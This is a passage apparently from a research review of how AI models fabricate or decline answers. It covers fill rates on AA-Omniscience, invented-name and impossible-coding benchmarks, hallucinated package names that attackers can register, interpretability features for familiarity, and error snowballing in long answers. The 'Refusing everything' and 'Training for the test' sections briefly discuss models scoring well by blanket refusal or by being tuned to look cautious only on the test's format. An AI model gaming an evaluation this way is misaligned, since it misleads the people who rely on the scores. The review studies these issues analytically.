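Fable 5 and Opus 5 had nearly the same fill rate, so Fable 5 gave fewer wrong answers only because it knew more. Fable 5.1 raised accuracy by another 2 points, but wrong answers rose equally, so the net score stayed at 43. The fill rate rose from 63% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1. Rounding makes each rate uncertain by about 4 points in either direction, which is not enough to explain the rise.

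The Opus models show a similar pattern over a longer period. Their fill rate rose from 48% for version 4.1 to 58% for 4.5 and 62% for 5. Yet wrong answers fell from 31% of the test for Opus 4.1 to 24% for Opus 5, because accuracy rose from 36% to 61%. Opus 5 therefore fabricated less overall, but it was more likely than Opus 4.1 to make up an answer when it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. The fill rate may have risen partly because the questions Opus 5 still misses are harder than those Opus 4.1 missed. The grader also changed during this period, which may have affected the figures.

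On version 1.1, the order of the two tiers reversed. Opus 5.5 had a fill rate of at most about 53%, compared with 69% for Fable 5.1, and a slightly better net score despite fewer correct answers. So within one company and one year, the higher tier guessed more, then the same amount, then more again. Anthropic's training choices probably affect guessing more than the size of its models does.

### Refusing everything

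A model can get a fill rate of zero by never answering. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of any model, at 1%. Its name indicates a billion parameters, so it cannot store many of the answers and presumably declined almost every question. Its low rate therefore doesn't show that it is better than Astra at recognising what it doesn't know.

This strategy ranks poorly on the net score only if other models do well. When the test launched, a model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues pointed this out themselves and suggested halving the penalty for wrong answers as a possible remedy. In practice, the lowest attempt rate at launch was 42% of the questions, and the next lowest was 65%. The leading models now score around 50, so refusing everything no longer puts a model near the top.

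The Intelligence Index handles refusals differently, giving up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for a low fill rate. A model that refuses every question therefore earns 5 points, while one with GPT-5's launch figures of 39% accuracy and an 81% fill rate would earn slightly less. Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4 points and Carbon about 10.3, so the scheme still favours models that combine high accuracy with a low fill rate.

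This also bears on Kalai and colleagues' argument that models keep guessing because of leaderboards. Since January 2026, a widely reported index has given developers credit when their models abstain. VentureBeat reported that accuracy and the fill rate each had a weight of 6.25% at first. Google's models became much more cautious that year, which fits the argument. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which has a fill rate of about 86%, after the index began rewarding abstention. The credit was small, and the timing alone cannot show that it influenced any developer.

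### How many correct answers did Carbon withhold?

Carbon did not give a full answer, right or wrong, to about 37% of the test questions. Nobody has published the result of making it answer them, so its 59% accuracy may understate what it knows.

Even so, Carbon's results are hard to explain by caution alone. If it would have matched Fable 5.1's 68% accuracy when forced to answer every question, it withheld 14% of its correct answers and 86% of its wrong ones. By the same calculation as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, this implies an AUROC of about 0.94. If Carbon could have answered 75% correctly, its AUROC would be about 0.88. It drops to 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues considered typical, only if Carbon could have answered about 78% correctly. That is 10 points above the highest accuracy any model achieved on the test.

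This is the best evidence so far against the view that models have improved mainly by learning more facts. However, it comes from one model, and the calculation assumes a bell curve and counts partial answers as abstentions. The questions were also short and asked with a prompt that encourages caution. When Fable 5.1, another leading developer's most knowledgeable model, doesn't answer correctly, it still usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

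### Training for the test

Developers know what AA-Omniscience rewards, and its prompt is public. A developer could train a model to be cautious when given a terse factual question with similar instructions, without making it more cautious in conversation.

Keeping questions private prevents a simpler kind of cheating, which is training on the test questions. Artificial Analysis initially published only a tenth of its questions, and removed them from version 1.1. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight in its index to private tests for the same reason. On version 1.1, the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Artificial Analysis made this comparison when it released the questions, before developers could have trained on them, so the close match shows that the public sample is representative.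 If a gap opened later, it could mean that developers had trained on the public questions.

Kalai and colleagues tested four of the same models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with prompts that contained only the question. Their results give some idea of how well the fill rates carry over.

| Model | Fill rate on AA-Omniscience | Fill rate on SimpleQA, question only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 48% |
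| Grok 4 | 64% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% to 88% | 97% |

Opus has the lowest rate on both tests and Gemini the highest, so the scores reflect real differences between the models. Grok 4 is an exception, because it looks fairly cautious on AA-Omniscience but guesses at nearly everything on SimpleQA. The instruction to admit ignorance probably explains much of this gap, since Grok 4 also gained more than the other three when Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule. Someone who chose Grok 4 for its 64% would find it much less careful without such an instruction.

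### Effort settings and backup models

Each score is for a model at a particular reasoning setting, but scores differ little among the highest settings. Opus 5 gained 1 point of accuracy and 2 points of net score from "xhigh" to "max", while Astra scored 1 point higher at "high" than at "xhigh".

Opus 5.5 may be an exception, because extra reasoning seems to have made it decline more often. At "xhigh" it answered 66% of version 1.1 correctly but missed the top three for net score, so its fill rate was probably at least 59%. At "max" its accuracy was no higher, and its fill rate was at most about 53%. The size of the change is uncertain because the figures are rounded.

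The recent Claude scores are also labeled as using a "fallback". For Fable 5 this was Opus 4.8, an earlier model that answered requests when Fable 5 did not. The score therefore reflects both models, and a cautious fallback could lower their combined fill rate without any change in Fable 5. The effect is probably minor on this test. Artificial Analysis says that questions blocked by every available service do not materially affect its scores, which suggests that few factual questions trigger a block.

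## Questions about things that do not exist

Fill rates from tests such as AA-Omniscience are hard to compare because each model's rate covers different questions and counts withheld correct answers as missing knowledge. Questions about invented names remove both problems. If a researcher made up a battle or a branch of chemistry, no model can have learned about it, so a larger model has no advantage and any detailed answer is a fabrication. Every model's accuracy is zero, so its fill rate equals its overall wrong-answer rate.

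A low fabrication rate is a good sign only if the model still answers questions about real things. The question "When was X founded?" assumes that X exists, so a model may supply a date because its training favours going along with the user, even if X looks unfamiliar. The prompt also gives no visible clue that anything is wrong, unlike OpenAI's questions about charts with the images removed.

### Sixty thousand invented names

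Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, generated names of nonexistent things from real names. To make a term, they replaced half the words in an existing term, sometimes with a blend of two other words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". To make an event or a creative work, they attached an uncommon word or phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched more than 2 trillion words and word fragments from web pages, books, academic papers and code, and discarded every name that appeared there. This left 36,901 terms and about 25,500 names of events, works and places, which they call entities.

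Some of these names are better tests than others. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list, but levamisole is a real drug, so a model could reasonably take the phrase to mean a rash caused by it. A reply based on that reading still counts as a hallucination unless the model adds a caveat. Two people rated a sample of the names and found them about as plausible as rare real ones, though the invented entities were less specific.

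The four main types of question asked whether the thing exists, what it means, when it appeared or happened, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. Six open models with 7 billion to 12 billion parameters wrongly confirmed the thing's existence 16% of the time when asked whether it exists, but explained its meaning 33% of the time when asked what it means. The average rate of such answers varied widely among models of similar size, from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma answered North Tarrytown, New York, when asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened.

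Jung and Gonen compared several model sizes in each of two families on about 2,300 of the names. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four question types.

| Model | Terms (derived) | Entities (derived) | Entities, "Does it exist?" | Entities, "Where?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 15.3% | 27.5% | 13.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 7.2% | 19.3% | 7.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 5.3% | 12.6% | 4.0% | 18.6% |
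| Qwen 3, 14B | 4.1% | 9.9% | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 9.6% | 27.0% | 8.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 11.3% | 5.1% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 22.3% | 21.0% | 8.0% | 36.2% |

Qwen 3 fabricated less with each increase in size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model fabricated more than twice as often as the 14-billion one. On entities, it fabricated about as often as the smallest model. Llama's fabrication rate doubled on terms and quadrupled on entities between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. All the models were asked about the same names, so these increases cannot come from larger models being left with more obscure questions, as they might on SimpleQA.

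Model size may still not be the cause of the rises. Alibaba and Meta may have post-trained their largest models differently. The smaller models' low rates also partly reflect general caution, since Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B declined relatively often even when asked about something real and common. Jung and Gonen did not run that check on the two largest models, so those models may just decline less often on any subject. Google's commercial models show no such jump. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14% on terms, compared with 23% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two were nearly level on entities, at 32% and 33%.

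Reasoning models had the widest gap between how often they denied that something exists and how often they declined to describe it. At its low reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b wrongly confirmed the existence of only 5% of the entities but gave a location for 80%. At the medium setting it gave a location for 68%, but it finished only about half of its replies to the location questions before reaching its length limit. The two percentages therefore cover different sets of questions, so the drop is weak evidence that longer reasoning helped.

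### Specialised models and rare real names

Jung and Gonen tested three pairs of models and got mixed results on whether extra training in medicine helps a model notice a fake medical term.

| Field | General model | Rate | Specialised model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90% | MedGemma 4B | 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 67% | BioMistral 7B | 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 64% | SaulLM 7B | 90% |

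The legal model fabricated answers about nine out of ten invented legal terms, far more than the general model it came from. MedGemma fabricated slightly more than half as often as its general counterpart, so specialised training does not always increase fabrication. Each developer used its own data and methods, and three pairs of models are too few to show which part of the training caused the differences.

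Few people ask chatbots about invented topics such as entermolecule chemistry, so the test is useful mainly if it predicts behaviour on obscure things that do exist. Abstention rates suggest that it does. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with those on rare real names and 0.32 with those on common real names. When models abstained, they did so in similar ways on invented and rare names, for example by admitting uncertainty or suggesting a typo.

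Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false statements about related subjects in 11 of them. A model can correctly decline to describe an invented event but still make up details about a real one.

### Impossible requests for code

Programmers install ready-made packages of code by name from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models with requests that included one for help with an npm package named dotenv-vault-lite, which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of the models, replied with an install command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models made the same mistake.

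Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that nobody can satisfy. Some ask for something a theorem rules out, such as an exact count of the different items in an endless stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a plausible package, feature or setting that does not exist. A smaller group contains misspelled names and altered versions of classic problems. They also wrote 91 similar requests that a programmer could satisfy, and the models wrongly refused these only once in 1,547 attempts. Refusals in this test therefore don't reflect the general caution that complicates the results on invented terms.

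| Size | Models | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but non-existent | npm packages and crates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or less | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The rates are the share of requests for which a model produced code, or a claim about code, with no basis in fact. Larger size appears to help much more with theorems than with names. The most likely reason is that impossibility theorems are facts that appear repeatedly in textbooks. A larger model can learn that a fixed amount of memory is not enough, just as it learns a birthday. No text lists the packages that nobody has written, so a model must infer that a name is fake from never having seen it. The fall from 84% to 32% may therefore reflect greater knowledge rather than a greater tendency to admit ignorance.

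Even the smaller improvement on plausible names depends heavily on one model. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, fabricated on 31% of these requests, so the other four large models must have averaged just under 70%, almost the same as the mid-sized group. On npm packages and crates, those four averaged about 94%, slightly worse than the mid-sized models. MiniMax-M3 also never answered 28 of the 361 requests, including eight that it could have satisfied, because it used up its whole output limit on reasoning.

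### How strong is the evidence on size?

Dasu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' order by size with their order by fabrication rate. A value of −1 would mean that every larger model fabricated less than every smaller one. The correlation was −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities and −0.47 for plausible names. If size made no difference, a correlation at least as strong as −0.47 would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the researchers treat the result for plausible names as a weak trend.

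With 17 models, neither correlation is precise. A standard approximation puts the first between about −0.9 and −0.3 and the second between about −0.8 and 0. These ranges overlap, so the correlations alone don't show that size helps more with theorems than with names. The difference between the size groups is more persuasive, but the groups differed in more than size. The four small models date from 2023 or 2024 and the five large ones from 2025 or 2026. The researchers also ran the large models at full precision but compressed the parameters of the other 12 to save memory, which may have made those 12 less accurate.

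Comparisons within a family remove some of these differences, but their results conflict. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, both fabricated on 46% of all the impossible requests. The larger one did slightly better on theorems (26% against 30%) and no better on plausible names (80% against 79%). However, the smaller model uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each word and the larger only 5.1 billion, so they differ less in computation than in total size. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the overall rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion. Alibaba released both models in 2024, and both ran with compressed parameters, so they are at least as well matched as the gpt-oss pair.

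The rates also include replies in which the model warned that the request might be impossible or the package might not exist, and then wrote the code anyway. These made up 19% of the hallucinations, while two thirds had no caveat. The model that sorted hallucinations into these types matched human labels only 67% of the time, so these shares are approximate.

The wording of a request affected fabrication about as much as a large difference in model size. Requests that began "For our internal docs" led to fabrication 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so other differences between the requests may account for part of this gap.

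### Packages that models choose themselves

The rates above come from tests in which the user supplied the false name, so they don't measure how often models name fake packages on their own. A model that chooses its own packages can keep to the ones it knows. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 replies to programming questions from five recent models and checked every package against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model wrote the reply. On the same questions in 2024, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%.

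Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3.2. It accepted every fake npm package and crate that Dasu and colleagues named, but when it chose JavaScript packages itself, only 2.9% of its mentions were of packages that did not exist. These results are compatible because only the first is a fill rate, measured entirely on requests about things the model could not know. The second also covers the many packages it did know, so a model can lower it by learning more real packages without becoming more likely to decline when it lacks knowledge.

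Even a rate of a few percent matters, because an attacker can register an invented name and put malware in the package. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Such attacks seem uncommon so far. About 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months, but at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

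Model size again predicted the rate poorly. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.6%, compared with 4.1% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the two belong to different generations.

### How a model registers that a name is familiar

A model needs some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar in order to decline a question about an invented one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models, as reported in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to names the model could recall facts about, such as the basketball player LeBron James. Another responded to names it could not recall facts about, including the invented player Wilson Brown and the altered film title "20 Angry Men".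 Both features responded this way for players, films, songs and cities.

The researchers then changed the features to see whether this affected the model's answers. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and even a question about a famous player. Removing it made the model decline much less often. Without any changes, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

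Ferrando and colleagues identified the features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusals to an existing representation of familiarity instead of creating a new one. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The changes made to the model's internal state were also very large, about twice its normal size, so the results show more clearly that the features can control refusals than how much they matter in ordinary use.

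Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they found that Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default and that "known entity" circuits could override the refusal, sometimes wrongly. On this account, the model is most likely to fabricate when it has seen a name often enough to override the refusal but has learned too little about it to answer.

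### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at a later step, where a model either starts an answer or starts to decline. The researchers took the scores that the model gives to possible first words of the reply and calculated

**margin = highest score for a word that starts an answer − highest score for a word that starts an abstention**

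Words of the second kind include "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the full reply 98% of the time. The margin is the sum of contributions from every part of the network, so the researchers could look for the parts that mattered most. In ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, they found that a median of about 5% of the parts largely determined the result. Parts that favoured answering tended to act early, and those that favoured abstaining tended to act later.

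Strengthening the abstention-promoting parts up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to 42%. Strengthening the parts that favour answering had the opposite effect. At far greater strengths, the parts that favour answering could almost eliminate needless refusals, but the abstention-promoting parts could not eliminate unsupported answers at any strength. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often detect that a question is unanswerable, but that the corrective signal comes too late and is too weak.

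The second half of that conclusion has weaker support. The method labels a part "abstention-promoting" if it favours answering more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. In the paper's example, such a part pushes the model towards an answer on every question. Removing the parts that supposedly favour answering also made the models answer more often. The experiments show that a small set of parts affects whether a model answers, but the labels make the parts' roles seem simpler than they are.

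The study's results for five model families are more useful for judging the effect of model size. They are averages over three sets of questions, one of open problems without known answers and two in which the supplied text may lack the necessary information. None of the three sets uses invented names.

| Family | AUROC of the margin, small → large | Answered when unanswerable | Declined when answerable |
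|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (4B → 9B) | 0.76 → 0.82 | 34% → 11% | 27% → 45% |
| Gemma 3 (4B → 12B) | 0.75 → 0.88 | 41% → 26% | 25% → 16% |
| Llama 3 (3B → 8B) | 0.72 → 0.81 | 32% → 21% | 39% → 46% |
| Ministral 3 (3B → 14B) | 0.82 → 0.88 | 24% → 36% | 29% → 9% |
| Phi-4 (4B → 14B) | 0.81 → 0.86 | 32% → 16% | 21% → 37% |

In every family, the larger model separated answerable from unanswerable questions better. The larger Gemma model was the only one that both gave fewer unsupported answers and declined fewer answerable questions. The larger Qwen, Llama and Phi models gave fewer unsupported answers but declined more answerable questions, while the larger Ministral model gave more unsupported answers and declined fewer answerable questions. A larger model that separates the questions better can therefore fabricate either more or less than a smaller one, depending on how readily it declines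 to answer.

### Does wider knowledge make invented names look familiar?

One explanation for the jumps in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3 70B is that a model that has learned more names will mistake more invented names for real ones. "Battle for Wagner" resembles the names of many real battles, and a model that has read about more of them may be less likely to recognize the name as new. The higher rates for BioMistral and SaulLM fit this idea. So do the tests by Dasu and colleagues, in which models fabricated on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name but on 94% of those with a well-formed fictional npm name. However, greater knowledge also helps with misspellings, because a model that knows the real package can correct the name.

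If the invented names were more familiar to the larger models, those models should also say more often that the things exist, a prediction that Jung and Gonen's results can partly test. Llama 3 70B confirmed the existence of 8.0% of the entities, barely more than the 7.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and for terms the rate fell from 14% to 11%. Yet it gave a location for 36% of the entities, compared with 4% for the smaller model. Qwen 3 fits the prediction somewhat better, because the share of entities it confirmed rose from 3.5% at 14 billion parameters to 8.0% at 32 billion. But that rise is less than 5 percentage points, compared with 27 points for questions about location.

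Most of the extra fabrication therefore came on questions that assumed the named thing existed, and the model would probably have said that many of these things did not exist if asked directly. This suggests that the larger models were more likely to accept a false assumption, not that they recognised many more of the names. The evidence isn't conclusive, because "Does it exist?" invites doubt, and a model might need a stronger signal of familiarity to say yes than to name a place.

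Other results also count against the idea that invented names generally seem more familiar to larger models. Qwen 3 fabricated less with each increase in size up to 14 billion parameters, although each larger model had presumably learned more names. MedGemma's medical training coincided with a large fall in fabrication. A direct test would compare small and large models from one family, before and after post-training, by measuring how strongly the features that Ferrando and colleagues found respond to the same invented names. If the "known" feature responded more in the larger pretrained models, wider knowledge would be at least part of the cause. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be how developers train the largest models to respond.

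## Long answers: whether one fabrication leads to more in larger models

Most of the tests so far score a single short answer. A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of claims, and an early invention may shape the rest. For example, a model that gives someone the wrong profession may then invent a career to match. If larger models were more prone to this, their advantage from knowing more would shrink as an answer went on. The account that fabrication comes from gaps in knowledge does not predict this effect.

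### Checking an answer claim by claim

Researchers score long answers by splitting them into claims. The sentence "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" makes three claims, about his nationality, profession and date of birth. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for biographies of 183 people and had human checkers look up each claim in Wikipedia. A model's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, leaving out requests the model declined. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, with 80% for well-known people and 16% for the most obscure.

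Min and colleagues built an automatic checker, used it on biographies of 500 more people, and found that accuracy rose with model size within each family. The three sizes of Alpaca, an early open model, answered every request and made about 17 claims per biography, so the larger versions did not improve by declining more or saying less. The sizes of Vicuna, another open model, are harder to compare because the 13-billion-parameter version declined 23% of requests and the 7-billion-parameter version only 9%.

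*HalluLens* (2025) reports that larger models also generally did better on LongFact, a 2024 test covering many subjects. LongFact's checker, SAFE, looks up each claim with Google. Unlike FActScore, which measures only accuracy, LongFact's score also depends on whether the answer contains as many facts as readers tend to want. LongFact has since become easy for leading models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPT-5 family's error rate on it can be as low as about 1%, even without web search.

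A claim marked as unsupported may still be true. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the automatic checkers with people who could search the whole internet. FActScore's checker agreed with these people on 70% of claims, and SAFE agreed on 84%. FActScore's checker did worse because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's page does not mention the director.

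In every model that Min and colleagues checked by hand, claims near the end of an answer were less accurate than those near the start. They suggested this happens because biographies tend to open with facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality, and because early errors may lead to later ones. The decline can be small in a stronger model. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, accuracy fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500.

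### Larger models start better and decline more in relative terms

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that this decline gets worse as models grow. He tested 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with reasoning switched off. Claude, using web search, labelled most of the claims as supported or unsupported, and Chakrabarti did not check those labels against human ones.

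The study fits a curve to each model's claims and reports the share of claims that are unsupported at the start of an answer and the relative rise in that share by the end. The table shows both figures for Qwen3 on LongFact++, an extended set of LongFact prompts, with the absolute rates they imply.

| Qwen3 size | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end (derived) | Absolute rise (derived) | Odds multiplied by (derived) |
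|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 points | 2.1 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 points | 2.7 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 points | 2.7 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 points | 2.2 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 points | 3.1 |

The relative rise in the share of unsupported claims is 11 times as large for the biggest model, which has 32 billion parameters, as for the smallest. But the biggest model is far more accurate throughout. Only 28% of its last claims are unsupported, less than half the rate for the smallest model's first claims. Its absolute rise is also larger than the smallest model's, at 17 percentage points compared with 9, but the largest absolute rise is at 4 billion parameters.

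The relative measure also limits how much a model with a high starting error rate can appear to degrade. If 63% of a model's claims are unsupported at the start, that rate cannot rise by more than 59%, because every claim would then be unsupported, whereas a rate of 11% could rise by 800%. This limit accounts for much of the study's headline figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation between two Qwen3 models on FActScore biographies. The relative rise was 5.8% at 1.7 billion parameters and 229.6% at 32 billion, but the smaller model started out wrong 90% of the time, so its rise could not have exceeded 11%.

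The odds that a claim is unsupported are the chance that it is unsupported divided by the chance that it is supported. Odds have no upper limit, so they can keep rising however high they start. On LongFact++, they rose much less over an answer in the smallest model than in the others, but the rise showed no clear trend with size from 4 billion parameters upward. The 95% intervals for the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter models overlap (2.5 to 3.0 and 2.7 to 3.6).

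On the FActScore biographies, the odds rose by a factor of 2.3 at 1.7 billion parameters and 5.2 at 32 billion, roughly a twofold difference instead of 39-fold. The 4-billion model had the steepest rise, at 5.9, while in the Llama family the smallest model did. The biographies covered only 64 people, so the estimates are imprecise. One estimate, 229.6%, has a margin of 79 points either way.

Chakrabarti's third test gives the claim more support. It used 48 subjects that people had asked chatbots about in real conversations. At the start of an answer, 89% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported, compared with 45% of the largest model's. By the end, the figures imply rates of about 92% and 85%, so the gap shrank from 44 percentage points to about 7. However, the test checked claims against a fixed set of ten web pages per subject and counted anything those pages did not mention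 as unsupported. If later claims tend to be more obscure, some of them may be true but missing from the pages.

### Errors that follow errors

A decline over the course of an answer could happen because the model runs out of facts it knows well. To look for a link between errors, Chakrabarti compared claims just after an unsupported claim with those just after a supported one. The table covers Qwen3 answers to LongFact++ prompts and includes only answers that contained both kinds of claim, which partly controls for how well the model knew the subject.

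| Qwen3 size | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

All four ratios have 95% intervals above 1, although the lowest (1.01 to 1.15) is only just above it. But the ratio rises mainly because the larger models make fewer errors after supported claims. The gap between the error rates after an error and after a supported claim grows from 6 percentage points in the smallest model to 20 or 21 in the other three, so it barely changes above 1.7 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was also more accurate just after an error than the smallest model was just after a supported claim.

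The models generated these answers by sampling each word at random according to its predicted probability. The trend was less regular when they always took the most probable word. The ratio then rose from 1.4 at 0.6 billion parameters to 2.1 at 4 billion, but fell to 1.7 at 8 billion. That check used only 32 prompts.

Runs of consecutive fabrications became shorter in larger models. Chakrabarti counted the fabrications that began a run separately from those that directly followed another. By these counts, the smallest model made about six more fabrications after each one that began a run, and the 8-billion-parameter model made about two. According to the paper's subtitle, hallucinations "snowball faster" in bigger models, which is true of the ratio but not of the number of false claims that follow an initial one.

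Checks that look for inconsistency between repeated answers may miss more of the later fabrications in a run. Chakrabarti tested a detector that compares a claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and flags it if they disagree. Its average score was 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that continued a run than for those that began one.

Errors can also cluster without causing one another. A model may have learned an actor's early life well and his later films badly, so its mistakes about the films will appear close together. Restricting the comparison to answers with both kinds of claim does not remove this problem.

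### Planting an error

A better test is to insert an error and see what follows. Zhao and colleagues did this with biographies written by GPT-4o. In one, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue from the altered sentence. The planted errors lowered accuracy in the first sentence from 97% to 83%. Accuracy in the second sentence was 91.5% with the planted errors and 92.0% without them, and accuracy across everything after the first sentence was slightly higher with them.

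Zhao and colleagues also found that errors in neighbouring claims were only weakly correlated, at about 0.1, and that there was no significant correlation between claims further apart. Accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. They conclude that later claims are less accurate mainly because the model runs out of reliable facts. This fits the modest decline in GPT-4o's biographies, but little in a biography depends on a birth date, and a wrong profession might lead to more errors.

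An experiment with arithmetic found a stronger effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At each turn, the model had to add a given word's number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a new reply as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically count again.

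The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models could keep a correct total for many more turns, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Earlier errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering. This is good evidence that a model's own mistakes can cause more mistakes, but the task supplied every number the models needed, so it does not test what they do when they lack a fact.

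### Steering a small model with a larger one

Chakrabarti ran an experiment on facts too, using a larger model from the same family as a reference. As the smaller model wrote, the method compared the two models' probabilities for each candidate word x:

**δ(x) = log p(x) under the smaller model − log p(x) under the larger model**

A positive δ marks a word that the smaller model rates more highly than the larger one does. The average of δ, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, measures how much the two models disagree overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly that disagreement is spread across the candidates. The average square of δ is the sum of the squared average and the variance:

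**E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]**

The smaller model cannot calculate the variance itself, because it has no access to the larger model's probabilities.

When the larger model gave a high probability to a word that the smaller one underrated, the method adjusted the smaller model's probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell from 35% to 13% in Qwen3 8B and from 22% to 9% in Qwen3 14B. Across six models, the relative reduction ranged from 35% to 74%, and every 95% interval excluded zero. The answers stayed the same length and the number of claims changed by at most 10%, so the improvement did not come from giving less information.

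These are best-case figures because Chakrabarti tried several settings and reported the best for each model, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The Qwen3 and OLMo results also come from only 20 to 23 answers per model, and the interval for Qwen3 4B runs from a reduction of 2 percentage points to 31. The method also needs a stronger model alongside the one being corrected, and anyone who had that model could often use it instead.

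The experiment does not isolate the effect of one error on the next either. The method intervened at an average of 16 to 48 points in each answer of about 250 words and word fragments, so it could have prevented many errors directly even if errors never led to others.

A narrower version of the experiment comes closer to testing whether one fabrication leads to another. Chakrabarti took answers with two unsupported claims in a row and adjusted the probabilities only between those claims. The new second claim was supported in 21% to 60% of cases. But because the study selected answers in which the second claim was unsupported, any rewrite would probably have fixed some of them.

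In the earlier table, the claim after an unsupported one was supported 32% of the time in Qwen3 1.7B, 40% in 4B and 50% in 8B. With the adjustment, the rates were 21% to 28%, 50% to 52% and 33% to 39%, so only the 4B model exceeded its ordinary rate. The comparison is inexact because the reruns reused the original random numbers, which makes them more likely to resemble the original answers. A fresh rerun without the adjustment would show whether the adjustment helped.

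### Conversations that require sources

Fan and colleagues tested commercial models in longer conversations. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model adds two follow-up questions to each. In the first three areas, the models must cite a source for every factual claim, and a checker reads the full source when it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source is wrong or does not support it. In programming, a whole reply fails if it uses a package or function that does not exist.

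| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
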